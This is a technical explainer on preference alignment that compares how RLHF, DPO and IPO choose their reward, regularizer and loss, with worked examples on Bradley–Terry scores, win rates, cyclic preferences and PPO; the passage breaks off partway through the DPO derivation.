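# Reward, regularizer and loss in preference alignment: how RLHF, DPO and IPO choose

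## The alignment objective and its three design choices

Preference alignment is a stage of language-model training that adjusts a model toward the responses people prefer. Before this stage, the model has learned to predict text from a very large corpus, and developers have usually also trained it on written examples of good answers. During preference alignment, raters compare two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one, and training makes the model more likely to produce the kind of response they picked.

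In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the oldest of the three methods, developers first train a separate network, the reward model, to score responses as raters would rank them. They then use reinforcement learning to train the language model to produce high-scoring responses. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) showed how to drop the reward model and train the language model directly on the raters' comparisons, a method now called DPO. *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) then proposed Identity Preference Optimization (IPO), which also trains directly on comparisons but optimizes a different reward and fits the labels with a different loss. All three methods trade off raising the reward of the model's responses against keeping the model close to where it started.

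### Preference data and the reference policy

A preference record consists of a prompt, two responses and a label marking the response the rater preferred. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) gives an example from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on the output of many language models. A user asks whether the model knows who the South African president is. Flan-T5-XXL answered "Jacob Zuma". GPT-4 named Cyril Ramaphosa as of its last update, and added that political positions can change and that the user should check recent sources. The rater preferred GPT-4's answer. In this field, x denotes the prompt, y_w the preferred ("winning") response and y_l the rejected ("losing") one.

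The record shows only which response the rater preferred, which is one bit of information. It does not include a grade for either response, the strength of the preference, or the reason for it. The rater may have cared about the correct name, the caution about dates, or the fuller answer. A training method has to infer quality from many such judgments.

Developers accept this because comparisons are easier to collect than ideal answers or numerical grades. Writing an ideal answer takes time and skill, and Liu and colleagues point out that properties such as tone or harmlessness are hard to express as one correct response. Zhao (2026) observes in *From Approximation to Emergence* that a rater may not know whether an answer deserves 7.3 or 8.1 and still be confident about which of two answers is safer or more accurate. The choice of pairs also matters, because the model learns only coarse distinctions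 if every rejected response is obviously bad, and the labels become noisy if the two responses are nearly alike.

Before preference training, developers use supervised fine-tuning (SFT) to train the pretrained model to imitate good written responses to a set of prompts. They then make two copies of the fine-tuned model. Preference training updates one copy and measures how far it has moved from the other, which stays frozen and is called the reference policy, π_ref.

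In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule that assigns probabilities to actions. Here the policy π is a language model, and an action is a whole response. The model assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or piece of a word) given everything before it. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in a response y gives π(y|x), the probability that the model produces y given the prompt x.

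In the textbook pipeline, the SFT model also writes the responses that raters compare, but developers often reuse public datasets whose responses came from other models. The PRISM record above, for example, pairs responses from two companies' models, neither of which need be the model being trained. A separate symbol, μ, is therefore useful for the comparison distribution, which generates the responses shown to raters. When the SFT model behind a dataset is unavailable, Rafailov and colleagues first fine-tune a model on the preferred responses and use it as π_ref, which narrows the gap between μ and π_ref without closing it.

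### Preference probabilities and the Bradley–Terry model

Raters disagree, so a label depends partly on who gave it. Azar and colleagues define the preference probability p(y ≻ y'|x) as the chance that a randomly drawn rater prefers y to y' for the prompt x. If 80 percent of raters would choose response A over response B, then p(A ≻ B) = 0.8. Nobody observes this probability directly, because each record contains only one rater's choice. In a dataset with one label per pair, every preference therefore looks unanimous.

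The Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for paired comparisons in general, connects these probabilities to scores. It assumes that each response has one number r(x, y), its Bradley–Terry score, and that

p(y ≻ y'|x) = σ( r(x, y) − r(x, y') ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The sigmoid function σ turns any real number into a probability. σ(0) is one half, large positive inputs give values near 1, and large negative inputs give values near 0. Its inverse is the log-odds, log( p / (1 − p) ), where log is the natural logarithm throughout. The same assumption can therefore be written in a form that is often easier to use, in which the log-odds of a preference equal the difference between two scores. An 80 percent preference has odds of 4 to 1, which corresponds to a score difference of log 4, or about 1.39. A 99 percent preference requires a difference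 of about 4.6, and a unanimous preference requires an infinite one.

This assumption about people makes predictions that can fail. Suppose raters prefer A to B at 4 to 1 and B to C at 4 to 1. The score gaps add, so the odds multiply, and the model predicts that raters prefer A to C at 16 to 1, or 94 percent. Raters who judge the first two pairs on accuracy and the third on brevity may not match this prediction. They may even prefer C to A, and no assignment of scores can reproduce such a cycle.

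The scores also have no natural zero. Adding 10 to the score of every response to a prompt doesn't change the differences between them, so the preference probabilities stay the same. Zhao concludes that a reward model's raw score doesn't measure absolute quality. A response that scores 3 on one prompt is not necessarily better than a response that scores 2 on another, because comparing responses to the same prompt doesn't determine how scores on different prompts relate.

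### The KL-regularized objective and its solution

Suppose for now that a reward r(x, y) is available for every response. The policy with the highest expected reward always gives the single highest-scoring response to each prompt. Rafailov and colleagues argue against using such a policy because the reward model is accurate only near the responses it was trained on, and because users want some variety in the responses. Zhao illustrates the first problem with answer length. Raters may prefer longer answers because the short ones in the dataset left out important qualifications. A reward model can then learn to associate length with quality, and a policy strongly optimized for that reward will pad its answers.

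Alignment methods therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from the reference policy. The objective, averaged over prompts, is

maximize over π: E[ r(x, y) ] − β KL( π(·|x) || π_ref(·|x) ),

where E denotes the average over responses y sampled from π. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is

KL( π || π_ref ) = Σ_y π(y|x) log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ).

The quantity inside the sum, log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ), is the log-ratio. It is positive for responses that are more likely under the policy than under the reference, and negative for those that are less likely. KL divergence is the average log-ratio over responses sampled from the policy. It is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. Because the average is weighted by the policy's probabilities, the divergence is large when the policy often produces responses that the reference rarely would. If the policy always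 gives the same response, and that response has probability 0.5 under the reference, the divergence is log 2, or about 0.69. If the reference probability is 0.001, the divergence is about 6.9.

The coefficient β (Azar and colleagues write τ) is the amount of reward subtracted for each unit of divergence. The larger β is, the closer the policy stays to the reference and the less it can change to increase reward.

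This objective has an exact solution, and the derivation takes only a few lines. Each prompt can be treated separately, so x drops out of the notation. For one prompt the objective is

Σ_y π(y) [ r(y) − β log( π(y) / π_ref(y) ) ].

Since r(y) equals β log exp( r(y)/β ), the reward can move inside the logarithm:

−β Σ_y π(y) log( π(y) / [ π_ref(y) exp( r(y)/β ) ] ).

This looks like a KL divergence, except that the expression in square brackets does not sum to one over all responses. Call its sum Z, and divide by it to obtain a proper distribution:

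π*(y) = π_ref(y) exp( r(y)/β ) / Z, where Z = Σ_y π_ref(y) exp( r(y)/β ).

The objective then becomes

β log Z − β KL( π || π* ).

The first term does not depend on π. The second is at most zero and reaches zero only when π = π*, so π* is the only optimal policy. The probability it gives each response is the reference probability times exp(reward/β), rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one.

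Zhao derives the same formula using a Lagrange multiplier, a method for maximizing a function under a constraint, here that probabilities sum to one. At the optimum, r(y) − β log( π*(y) / π_ref(y) ) has the same value for every response. Moving a little probability from one response to another would therefore change the reward and the penalty by equal amounts, so no such move improves the objective. Rafailov and colleagues derive DPO by using the same identity to compute a reward from a policy.

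For example, suppose the reference policy produces responses A and B with probability 0.5 each, and the reward of A exceeds that of B by log 4. The reference odds are even, so the optimal odds of A against B are exp(log 4 / β) = 4^(1/β).

| β | Optimal odds, A to B | Probability of A | KL divergence to the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 16 to 1 | 0.94 | 0.47 |
| 1 | 4 to 1 | 0.80 | 0.19 |
| 2 | 2 to 1 | 0.67 | 0.06 |

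We can check the middle row by hand, using a reward of 0 for B and log 4, or 1.386, for A. At β = 1, the optimal policy has an expected reward of 1.109 and a divergence penalty of 0.193, for a net value of 0.916. Staying at the reference and always answering A both have a lower net value of 0.693. The reference has an expected reward of 0.693 and no penalty, while always answering A has a reward of 1.386 and a penalty of 0.693.

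In that row the policy gives A 80 percent of the time, exactly as often as raters prefer it. The two figures match here because β = 1 and the reference gives both responses equal probability, but in general they differ. If the reference gives A a probability of only 0.1, then at β = 1 the reward multiplies A's odds of 1 to 9 by 4, and the policy gives A only 31 percent of the time. At β = 0.5 the figure rises to 64 percent. A response to which the reference assigns zero probability stays at zero whatever its reward.

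With a very large β, the optimal policy is essentially the reference policy. With a β near zero, it puts almost all probability on the highest-reward response among those the reference can produce. The zero of the Bradley–Terry scores is arbitrary, but adding a constant to every reward for a prompt multiplies both the numerator of π* and the sum Z by the same factor. Rafailov and colleagues use this to show that rewards that differ only by such constants lead to the same optimal policy.

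For a real language model, nobody can compute the formula's target directly, because Z is a sum over all possible responses. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^470 responses of 100 tokens. The derivation also lets π be any distribution, but a neural network can represent only some distributions. Zhao therefore separates the objective from the algorithm that approximates its solution. RLHF typically uses proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement-learning algorithm that samples responses from the current policy, scores them, subtracts the penalty and updates the policy in limited steps. DPO aims at the same π* by fitting the policy to the preference records.

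### Reward, regularizer and loss

The discussion so far assumes a known reward. In practice, developers have only preference records, and they must answer three questions to train a policy from them.

The *reward* is what the policy should maximize. Candidates include the Bradley–Terry score and the win rate, which is the average probability that a response beats one drawn from the comparison distribution μ. Because the win rate is a probability, it stays between 0 and 1 even when raters unanimously prefer one response to another and the gap between the two responses' Bradley–Terry scores is infinite.

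The *regularizer* determines how the objective measures distance from the reference policy and how strongly it penalizes that distance. The KL divergence with coefficient β is one option, and other divergences could replace it.

The third choice, the *loss*, determines how heavily each kind of misfit to the labels counts. Training may fit the scores of a reward model or the log-ratios of the policy itself. A logistic loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the fitted model assigned to the rater's choice. A squared loss penalizes the fitted quantity's squared distance from a fixed target.

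| Method | Reward | Regularizer | Loss on the labels | Separate reward model? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF | Bradley–Terry score | β times KL divergence to the reference | Logistic | Yes |
| DPO | Bradley–Terry score | β times KL divergence to the reference | Logistic | No |
| IPO | Win rate against μ | β times KL divergence to the reference | Squared | No |

RLHF and DPO differ only in the last column. IPO keeps the regularizer but changes the reward and the loss. It is still an instance of the same objective. Azar and colleagues note that ordinary RLHF could optimize it, with the win rate as the reward, and they treat both rewards as special cases of a more general objective, ΨPO. *Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025) also presents IPO as the RLHF objective with a new reward, but it takes the opposing responses in the win rate from the reference policy, so μ = π_ref.

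The choice in the last column also affects which responses a method can train on. A reward model can score responses that no rater has seen, so RLHF can train online, on responses that the policy samples as it learns. Standard DPO and IPO train offline, on a fixed set of labeled pairs. An experiment in which RLHF outperforms DPO has therefore changed at least two things, the separate reward model and the source of the training responses.

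Other divisions of the field are possible. Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, also use three axes: the preference model, the regularization and the data, the last of which covers the online–offline distinction. Their scheme has no separate place for the loss on the labels, and it shows in their entry for IPO, whose preference model they give as "squared margin". That phrase describes how IPO fits labels. It leaves out what IPO rewards, and a reader could not tell from it whether IPO's behavior comes from the bounded win rate or from the squared loss. (They also apply the name ΨPO to a family of losses, where Azar and colleagues mean an objective.)

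Distinguishing the reward from the loss matters because new methods seldom change only one part at a time. SimPO (Simple Preference Optimization), a successor to DPO, removes the reference policy, divides each response's log-probability by its length, and adds a target margin by which the preferred response should win. If SimPO beats DPO on some test, any one of these changes or a combination of them could be responsible. Li (2026) notes in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* that papers also report results on different base models, datasets and evaluations, which makes comparisons between them unreliable. Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) had raised much the same problem in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, so they varied the preference data, the learning algorithm, the reward model and the prompts used in policy training one at a time.

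Controlled experiments of this kind remove differences in the rest of the training setup. Li put 51 algorithms into one codebase, where two offline runs on the same model and data differ only in the code that computes the loss. But that code can include more than one design choice. Replacing DPO's formula with IPO's alters a single function, and it changes both the reward the policy is trained to maximize and how training fits the labels.

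## The reward: Bradley–Terry scores and win rates

To separate the reward from the loss, we need a setting with no labels to fit. Azar and colleagues' ΨPO objective (Ψ is the Greek letter psi) provides one by treating the preference probabilities p(y ≻ y'|x) as known. It varies only how those probabilities become a reward.

### One objective for both rewards

For a single prompt, ΨPO is

maximize over π: E[ Ψ( p(y ≻ y') ) ] − β KL( π || π_ref ).

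The average is over responses y sampled from the policy and opponents y' sampled from the comparison distribution μ. Ψ can be any non-decreasing function of a probability, so raising a response's probability of beating an opponent never lowers its reward.

The policy has no influence on the opponent, so the average over opponents can come first. It gives each response a number,

g(y) = Σ_y' μ(y') Ψ( p(y ≻ y') ),

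and ΨPO becomes the KL-regularized objective of the previous section with g as its reward. The optimal policy is therefore proportional to π_ref(y) exp( g(y)/β ), and choosing Ψ amounts to choosing a reward.

Take Ψ to be the log-odds, Ψ(q) = log( q / (1 − q) ). If the Bradley–Terry model holds, the log-odds of a preference equal the difference between two scores, so

g(y) = Σ_y' μ(y') [ r(y) − r(y') ] = r(y) − Σ_y' μ(y') r(y').

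The last sum is the same for every y, so it does not affect the optimal policy. ΨPO with log-odds therefore has the same solution as DPO and as RLHF with the Bradley–Terry score as its reward. The comparison distribution μ does not affect the solution either, because the reward gap between two responses is the difference between their scores for any μ.

The first step of the proof assumes the Bradley–Terry model. Without that assumption, g is still an average of log-odds, but it may not match the scores a reward model would learn from the same raters.

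Now let Ψ be the identity function, Ψ(q) = q. The reward becomes

g(y) = Σ_y' μ(y') p(y ≻ y'),

which is the win rate of y against μ. This is IPO's reward, and the identity function gives the method its name. Nothing in this step depends on how raters choose, so every response has a win rate even when preferences form a cycle. The price is that μ stays in the formula.

Log-odds and win rate treat near-unanimous preferences very differently. Raising a preference from 50 to 80 percent adds log 4, or 1.386, to the log-odds, and raising it from 99 to 99.75 percent adds almost the same amount. The win rate against the same opponent rises by 0.3 in the first case and by 0.0075, a fortieth as much, in the second. Azar and colleagues consider the log-odds weighting undesirable for this reason, but whether it is depends on why raters object. Cutting objections by three quarters may deserve a large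 reward if the one rater in a hundred who objects has noticed a dangerous error, but it deserves almost none if that rater misread the question.

### The two rewards on a single pair

Suppose raters prefer A to B with probability p = 0.8, and the reference policy and μ both give the two responses equal probability. The Bradley–Terry scores differ by 1.386. A response compared with itself counts as a tie, so A's win rate is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.65 and B's is 0.35, a gap of 0.3. At β = 1, the optimal policy produces A with probability σ(1.386) = 0.80 under the Bradley–Terry reward and σ(0.3) = 0.574 under the win rate.

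This comparison makes the win rate look more conservative than it is, because β measures reward per unit of divergence and the two rewards are in different units. A win-rate policy with β = 0.3/1.386, or about 0.216, also produces A 80 percent of the time. The last column of the table uses that value.

| p(A ≻ B) | Bradley–Terry gap | Win-rate gap | Probability of A: Bradley–Terry, β = 1 | Win rate, β = 1 | Win rate, β = 0.216 |
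|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.405 | 0.1 | 0.60 | 0.525 | 0.61 |
| 0.8 | 1.386 | 0.3 | 0.80 | 0.574 | 0.80 |
| 0.99 | 4.595 | 0.49 | 0.99 | 0.620 | 0.91 |
| 0.999 | 6.907 | 0.499 | 0.999 | 0.622 | 0.91 |
| 1 | infinite | 0.5 | 1 | 0.622 | 0.91 |

With the units matched, the policies nearly agree up to p = 0.8 and separate above it. The Bradley–Terry gap grows without limit as p approaches 1, while the win-rate gap stops at 0.5. If preferences are truly unanimous, the Bradley–Terry optimum never produces B at any positive β. The win-rate optimum gives A with probability σ( 1/(2β) ), so a larger β still pulls it toward the reference. (A dataset in which all the labels for a pair happen to agree raises the same problem for DPO, which the section on losses takes up.)

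With only two responses, the choice of opponent distribution μ does not affect IPO, because the gap between their win rates is p − 1/2 for every μ. With three or more responses, the gaps can depend on μ.

### A four-response example with a cycle

Azar and colleagues also test DPO and IPO on four responses with a uniform reference policy. Each entry below is the probability that raters prefer the row response to the column response.

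| | y1 | y2 | y3 | y4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| y1 | 0.5 | 0.99 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| y2 | 0.01 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| y3 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| y4 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.5 |

Most raters prefer y1 to y2, y2 to y3, and y3 to y1, in a cycle. y4 is outside the cycle and beats each of the others 75 percent of the time. The paper reports that at β = 0.1 IPO picks y4 and DPO picks y1, and it attributes DPO's choice to the lopsided win rate of 0.99 within the cycle.

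That result does not follow from the table if the data contain every pair equally often, because a Bradley–Terry fit then ranks responses by win rate, and y4 has the highest.

The proof is short. Let s(y) be the fitted scores. With unlimited data, maximum likelihood minimizes

−Σ_y Σ_y' μ(y) μ(y') p(y ≻ y') log σ( s(y) − s(y') ).

Setting the derivative with respect to s(y) to zero gives, for every response y,

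Σ_y' μ(y') σ( s(y) − s(y') ) = Σ_y' μ(y') p(y ≻ y').

The right side is the win rate of y, and the left side is the win rate the fitted model predicts for y. Let F(t) = Σ_y' μ(y') σ( t − s(y') ), so that the left side is F(s(y)). F is strictly increasing and is the same for every response, so a response has a higher fitted score exactly when it has a higher win rate.

Voting theorists call this average win rate the Borda count. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved the result for pairs sampled uniformly. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, extended it to DPO and to any μ, provided that both responses in a pair are drawn independently from μ. They point out that IPO's objective is the same Borda count.

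Applied to the table with a uniform μ, the calculation gives these values:

| | Win rate | Average log-odds | Fitted Bradley–Terry score | DPO optimum, β = 0.1 | IPO optimum, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| y1 | 0.4975 | 0.60 | −0.02 | below 0.001 | 0.117 |
| y2 | 0.3775 | −1.15 | −0.54 | below 0.001 | 0.035 |
| y3 | 0.4375 | −0.27 | −0.28 | below 0.001 | 0.064 |
| y4 | 0.6875 | 0.82 | 0.83 | above 0.999 | 0.783 |

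All three candidate rewards rank the responses in the same order, with y4 first. DPO's optimal policy almost always produces y4, while IPO's produces one of the other responses 22 percent of the time. The fitted scores describe the raters badly. They predict that raters prefer y1 to y2 63 percent of the time, when the actual figure is 99 percent, and that they prefer y1 to y3 56 percent of the time, when 75 percent of raters prefer y3.

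The paper's explanation works better for the average log-odds, where one lopsided pair can outweigh all the others. But even the average log-odds would put y1 first only if p(y1 ≻ y2) rose from 0.99 to above about 0.996. The Bradley–Terry fit would still put y4 first, because y1's win rate cannot exceed 0.5 while it loses to y3 and y4 three times out of four. So when preferences don't fit the Bradley–Terry model, ΨPO with log-odds and DPO are different objectives, and a conclusion about one may not hold for the other.

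Unequal sampling could still produce the reported split. The proof assumes that every response is compared with the same distribution of opponents. If y1 is compared with y2 far more often than with y3 or y4, the function F differs between responses, and the proof no longer guarantees a ranking by win rate. If the other five pairs appear equally often, y1 overtakes y4 in the Bradley–Terry fit once the pair y1–y2 appears more than about 22 times as often as each of them. With IPO's squared loss, y4 stays first however often that pair appears, though its lead shrinks almost to nothing.

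The main text does not give how often each pair appeared in this experiment, so oversampling is only a possible explanation for the split. A small sample of labels could also explain it. In both cases the split would come from the data and the loss, and would not show that the two rewards disagree about the best response.

### When no score fits the preferences

The poor fit in the four-response example is not a matter of too little data or too small a network. Write f(y, y') for the log-odds that raters prefer y to y'. If a score generates the preferences, then for any three responses

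f(y1, y2) + f(y2, y3) + f(y3, y1) = 0,

because each score enters the sum once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. Wills, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization*, use the name curl for this sum. Their triangle-curl is the average squared curl over three independent draws from the comparison distribution.

They prove that triangle-curl is zero exactly when a Bradley–Terry score exists. If the curl is zero, we can fix any response y0 and let each response's score be its log-odds against y0. Since the curl around the triangle y, y', y0 is zero, f(y, y') equals the difference between the scores of y and y'.

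In the example above, the cycle y1, y2, y3 has a curl of 4.60 + 1.10 + 1.10 = 6.79, and the triangle-curl of the whole table is about 6.5. Preferences can also violate the condition without any cycle. If raters prefer A to B, B to C and A to C, each with probability 0.8, the ranking is consistent, but the curl is 1.386 + 1.386 − 1.386 = 1.386.

Wills and colleagues then show that the best possible score's average logistic loss exceeds that of the best predictor that can assign any probability to any pair by at most the triangle-curl divided by 24. If all the probabilities stay at least a fixed distance from 0 and 1, the excess is also at least some positive multiple of the triangle-curl. A larger network reduces the error from limited capacity but not this excess. For the four-response table, the upper bound is 0.27 and the fitted scores' actual excess is about 0.10.

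Developers cannot yet use triangle-curl as a routine check, because it depends on the true preference probabilities and the paper leaves estimating it to future work. A dataset with a single pair of responses per prompt contains no triangles. The theory also assumes finite log-odds, which excludes unanimous preferences.

A Bradley–Terry score cannot fit cyclic preferences exactly, but IPO avoids this problem because its target for a pair is the difference between two win rates, and such differences always sum to zero around a triangle. The win rate omits the cyclic part of the preferences. If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with probability 2/3, then all three have a win rate of 0.5 against a uniform μ, and IPO's optimum is the reference policy. DPO's optimum is also the reference policy, since the fitted scores are equal.

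A cycle like that one can arise even when every rater's ranking is consistent. If one third of raters rank the responses A, B, C, another third B, C, A, and the rest C, A, B, then two thirds prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A.

Noisy raters who each obey the Bradley–Terry model can also violate it collectively. Shirali and colleagues give an example with two equally common types of rater. One type assigns scores of 6, 1 and 2 to responses y1, y2 and y3, and the other assigns 3, 9 and 2. Pooled, the raters prefer y1 to y2 49.8 percent of the time, y2 to y3 63.4 percent, and y3 to y1 14.3 percent. The curl, which is the sum of the three log-odds, is −1.25 rather than zero, so no single set of Bradley–Terry scores reproduces these figures.

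Under independent sampling, a method that fits one score to conflicting preferences ranks responses by win rate. Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a hypothetical chatbot for college applicants. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid program for low-income students. A few users need the information badly. Because the labels don't record how strong a preference is, the majority's slight annoyance outweighs the minority's large benefit. Training then teaches the chatbot to mention the grant less, although mentioning it has the higher average value.

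More labels would not solve this. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no deterministic algorithm can always recover the ordering by average utility, even from unlimited anonymous comparisons. They also show that the Bradley–Terry ranking agrees with average utility if the variation in raters' opinions is independent across responses and has the same well-behaved distribution for each response.

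Their experiment on real labels shows that a pooled score can hide large differences between the criteria raters used. They trained reward models on HH-RLHF, a dataset in which raters judged some pairs for helpfulness and others for harmlessness, and tested them on prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. A model trained only on the harmlessness labels scored the harmful answer above the safe one for 3.7 percent of these prompts. A model trained only on the helpfulness labels did so for 52.4 percent, and one trained on both sets for 25.1 percent. Dropping the helpfulness labels did not solve the problem, because the harmlessness model was no better than chance at judging helpfulness.

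None of this favors IPO's reward over DPO's. With independent sampling the two rank responses identically, and both discard the strength of individual preferences.

### The choice of opponent

A more specific objection to the win rate is that it depends on which responses it is measured against. Suppose three responses satisfy the Bradley–Terry model, with A beating B at 4:1 and B beating C at 4:1. The Bradley–Terry gap between A and B is 1.386 whatever else the dataset contains. If μ produces only A and B, their win-rate gap is 0.3. If μ almost always produces C, which both beat easily, the gap falls to 0.14. At β = 0.1 with a uniform reference, this change in μ alone lowers IPO's optimal odds of A against B from 20:1 to about 4:1.

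In that example, only the size of the gap changes. Every choice of μ gives the same ranking when the Bradley–Terry model holds, but otherwise the ranking can change too, under DPO as well as IPO. In the example of the two rater types, Shirali and colleagues start with only y1 and y2, and y2 has the slightly higher win rate. Adding y3, which neither type likes best, puts y1 ahead by about 0.62 to 0.55 under uniform sampling, which reverses the ranking for both IPO and DPO.

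Shirali and colleagues found similar sensitivity in a Pew Research Center survey that asked 5,101 people how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle for their next purchase. They used the answers to estimate scores for Republicans, Democrats and everyone else, then calculated win rates for the four possible answers. Shifting one fifth of the probability in the comparison distribution changed which answer came first. The scores depend on an assumed model of choice, so this is evidence more about plausible preferences than about a trained chatbot.

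The dependence matters most when μ differs from what the policy can produce. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, build such a case with three responses. In a version with numbers, 97 percent of users value a at 0.2, b at 0 and c at 1. The other 3 percent value b at 1 and both a and c at 0. Each user's choices follow a Bradley–Terry model in which a response's score is 5 times the user's value for it. Users choose a over b 71 percent of the time. Both usually lose to c, but b wins 3.6 percent of the time and a only 3.2 percent, because the users who value b almost always choose it over c.

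Suppose c is 148 times as common in the comparison data as either a or b. Almost every comparison involving a or b is then against c, and b has a higher win rate and fitted score than a. If the reference policy rarely produces c, the KL penalty keeps c rare in the tuned policy too. The tuned policy then mostly produces a or b, and a weak penalty lets it shift toward b, even though b's average value to users is 0.03 and a's is 0.194.

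Gölz and colleagues measure such losses by distortion, the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average value to the average value a method achieves. For RLHF and DPO, distortion can grow exponentially with the factor that multiplies users' values (5 in the example). If the two responses in a pair are not independent draws, distortion has no upper bound. These results describe constructed worst cases and do not show how often real datasets come close to them.

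Online IPO answers the objection by replacing the fixed opponent μ with the current policy (Calandriello, Guo and colleagues, 2024, *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation*). At each step, the policy generates two responses to a prompt, a separately trained preference model estimates which one raters would prefer, and training applies IPO's loss to the pair. The next pair comes from the updated policy, so the opponent improves along with it.

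Training of this kind can settle only at a policy that satisfies

π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) exp( p(y ≻ π) / β ),

where p(y ≻ π) is the win rate of y against the policy's own responses. Since π appears on both sides, this is a condition to satisfy and not a formula to evaluate. Calandriello and colleagues interpret it as a game. Two players each choose a policy, and each receives its win rate against the other, minus β times its own KL divergence from the reference, plus β times the other player's. The condition states that π is the best reply to itself. Two players who both use π are therefore in a Nash equilibrium, where neither can gain by changing policy alone.

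Suppose that, for the four responses in the table, μ gives y2 a probability of 0.7 and the others 0.1 each. Because y1 beats y2 so reliably, its win rate rises to 0.793, ahead of y4 at 0.725. At β = 0.1, the optimum of offline IPO puts 65 percent of its probability on y1 and 33 percent on y4. DPO's fit also ranks y1 first in this case. The equilibrium of online IPO does not depend on μ, and it puts about 80 percent on y4 and about 7 percent on y1.

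Without y4, none of the three remaining responses beats both of the others. Against a uniform μ, y1 has the highest win rate, 0.58, so offline IPO with a very small β almost always answers y1, even though raters prefer y3 to y1 75 percent of the time. With no KL penalty, the equilibrium policy answers y3 about half the time and y1 and y2 about a quarter each, and no response beats this mixture more than half the time.

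A Nash equilibrium also has a guarantee that optimizing against a fixed opponent lacks. Gölz and colleagues prove that, when the factor multiplying users' values is large, the equilibrium policy's distortion grows only in proportion to that factor, for any comparison distribution and reference policy. At a factor of 5, the bound is about 2.5. When each user provides one comparison, no method can guarantee lower distortion across all problems. The result covers the KL-regularized game, which is the same as online IPO's game up to a change of scale. In the example with a, b and c, a policy confined to a and b is compared only against those two, and a wins 71 percent of the time.

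Moving DPO online does not have the same effect. Calandriello and colleagues show that, if the Bradley–Terry model holds, RLHF's solution remains a stationary point of online DPO (a policy at which the expected update is zero). The Bradley–Terry reward does not depend on the opponent, so changing the opponent does not change DPO's target.

Finding the equilibrium requires judging the policy's new responses during training, and human raters are too slow to do this at every step. Calandriello and colleagues instead used a preference model with 3 billion parameters to train a policy with 770 million. DPO and offline IPO were attractive because they don't need this separate model. The preference model is also trained on a fixed dataset, so its estimates become less reliable as the policy's responses become less like those in the dataset.

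## Separate and implicit reward models in RLHF and DPO

The previous section treated the preference probabilities as known, but in practice developers have only labels. RLHF trains a separate network to fit Bradley–Terry scores to the labels, then uses those scores as the reward when training the policy. DPO computes the scores from the policy's own probabilities, so it fits the labels and trains the policy in a single step.

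### The reward model in RLHF

OpenAI's InstructGPT is the standard historical example of RLHF. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang et al., 2022) describes how it was made. OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-3 on demonstrations for about 13,000 prompts, collected comparisons on 33,000 prompts to train the reward model, and used 31,000 prompts without human labels for reinforcement learning.

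To build the reward model, they took a fine-tuned language model and removed its last layer, which scores every possible next token. In its place they put a layer that outputs one number for the whole response. Training minimizes

−E[ log σ( r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l) ) ],

which is the logistic loss averaged over the labeled pairs. If the preferred response scores 2 and the rejected one scores 1, the loss on that pair is 0.31. With the two scores swapped it is 1.31. Liu and colleagues point out that if only the new last layer is trainable, this is ordinary logistic regression on the difference between two feature vectors, one for each response.

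The labelers ranked between four and nine responses per prompt, which gives 6 to 36 pairs. Shuffling the pairs into one dataset made the reward model overfit in a single pass, because each response appeared in up to eight pairs. Ouyang and colleagues instead processed all the pairs from a prompt together, which also meant running the network only once per response. The reward model had 6 billion parameters even when the policy had 175 billion, partly because training a 175-billion-parameter reward model could be unstable. In cross-validation, reward models predicted labelers' choices 70 to 72 percent of the time, while labelers agreed with one another about 73 percent of the time.

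### Training the policy with PPO

The reward model is now frozen. The policy generates responses to a batch of prompts (512 in InstructGPT). The reward model scores each finished response, and the training code subtracts β times the log-ratio, token by token (β = 0.02 in InstructGPT). The average of the result is the KL-regularized objective from the first section.

Text consists of discrete tokens, so gradients can't pass from the reward back through a sampled response. PPO instead makes a sampled token more likely if the response turned out better than expected and less likely if it turned out worse. The expectation comes from another network, the value function, which predicts the reward still to come from each point in the response. The advantage, A, is the difference between the outcome and this prediction.

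One batch serves for several updates, and after the first of them the policy is no longer the one that wrote the responses. PPO therefore limits how much a batch can change it. Let ρ be a token's current probability divided by its probability when the batch was generated. PPO maximizes the average of

min( ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A ),

where clip confines ρ to the given range and ε was 0.2 for InstructGPT. If a token had probability 0.30 and a positive advantage, the objective stops rewarding increases beyond 0.36. Clipping limits the distance from the previous policy, whereas the KL penalty limits the distance from the reference, which never moves.

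InstructGPT's policies were trained in this way on 256,000 sampled responses. The final models also trained on pretraining text during PPO, because performance on public benchmarks had dropped without it. This adds a third term to their objective, so the optimal policy is not exactly the π* of the first section.

### Deriving DPO

DPO starts from the formula for the optimal policy, π_r(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp( r(x, y)/β ) / Z(x). Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

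r(x, y) = β log( π_r(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) + β log Z(x).

Nobody can compute Z(x), but it depends only on the prompt, so it cancels in the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, which is all that the Bradley–Terry model uses:

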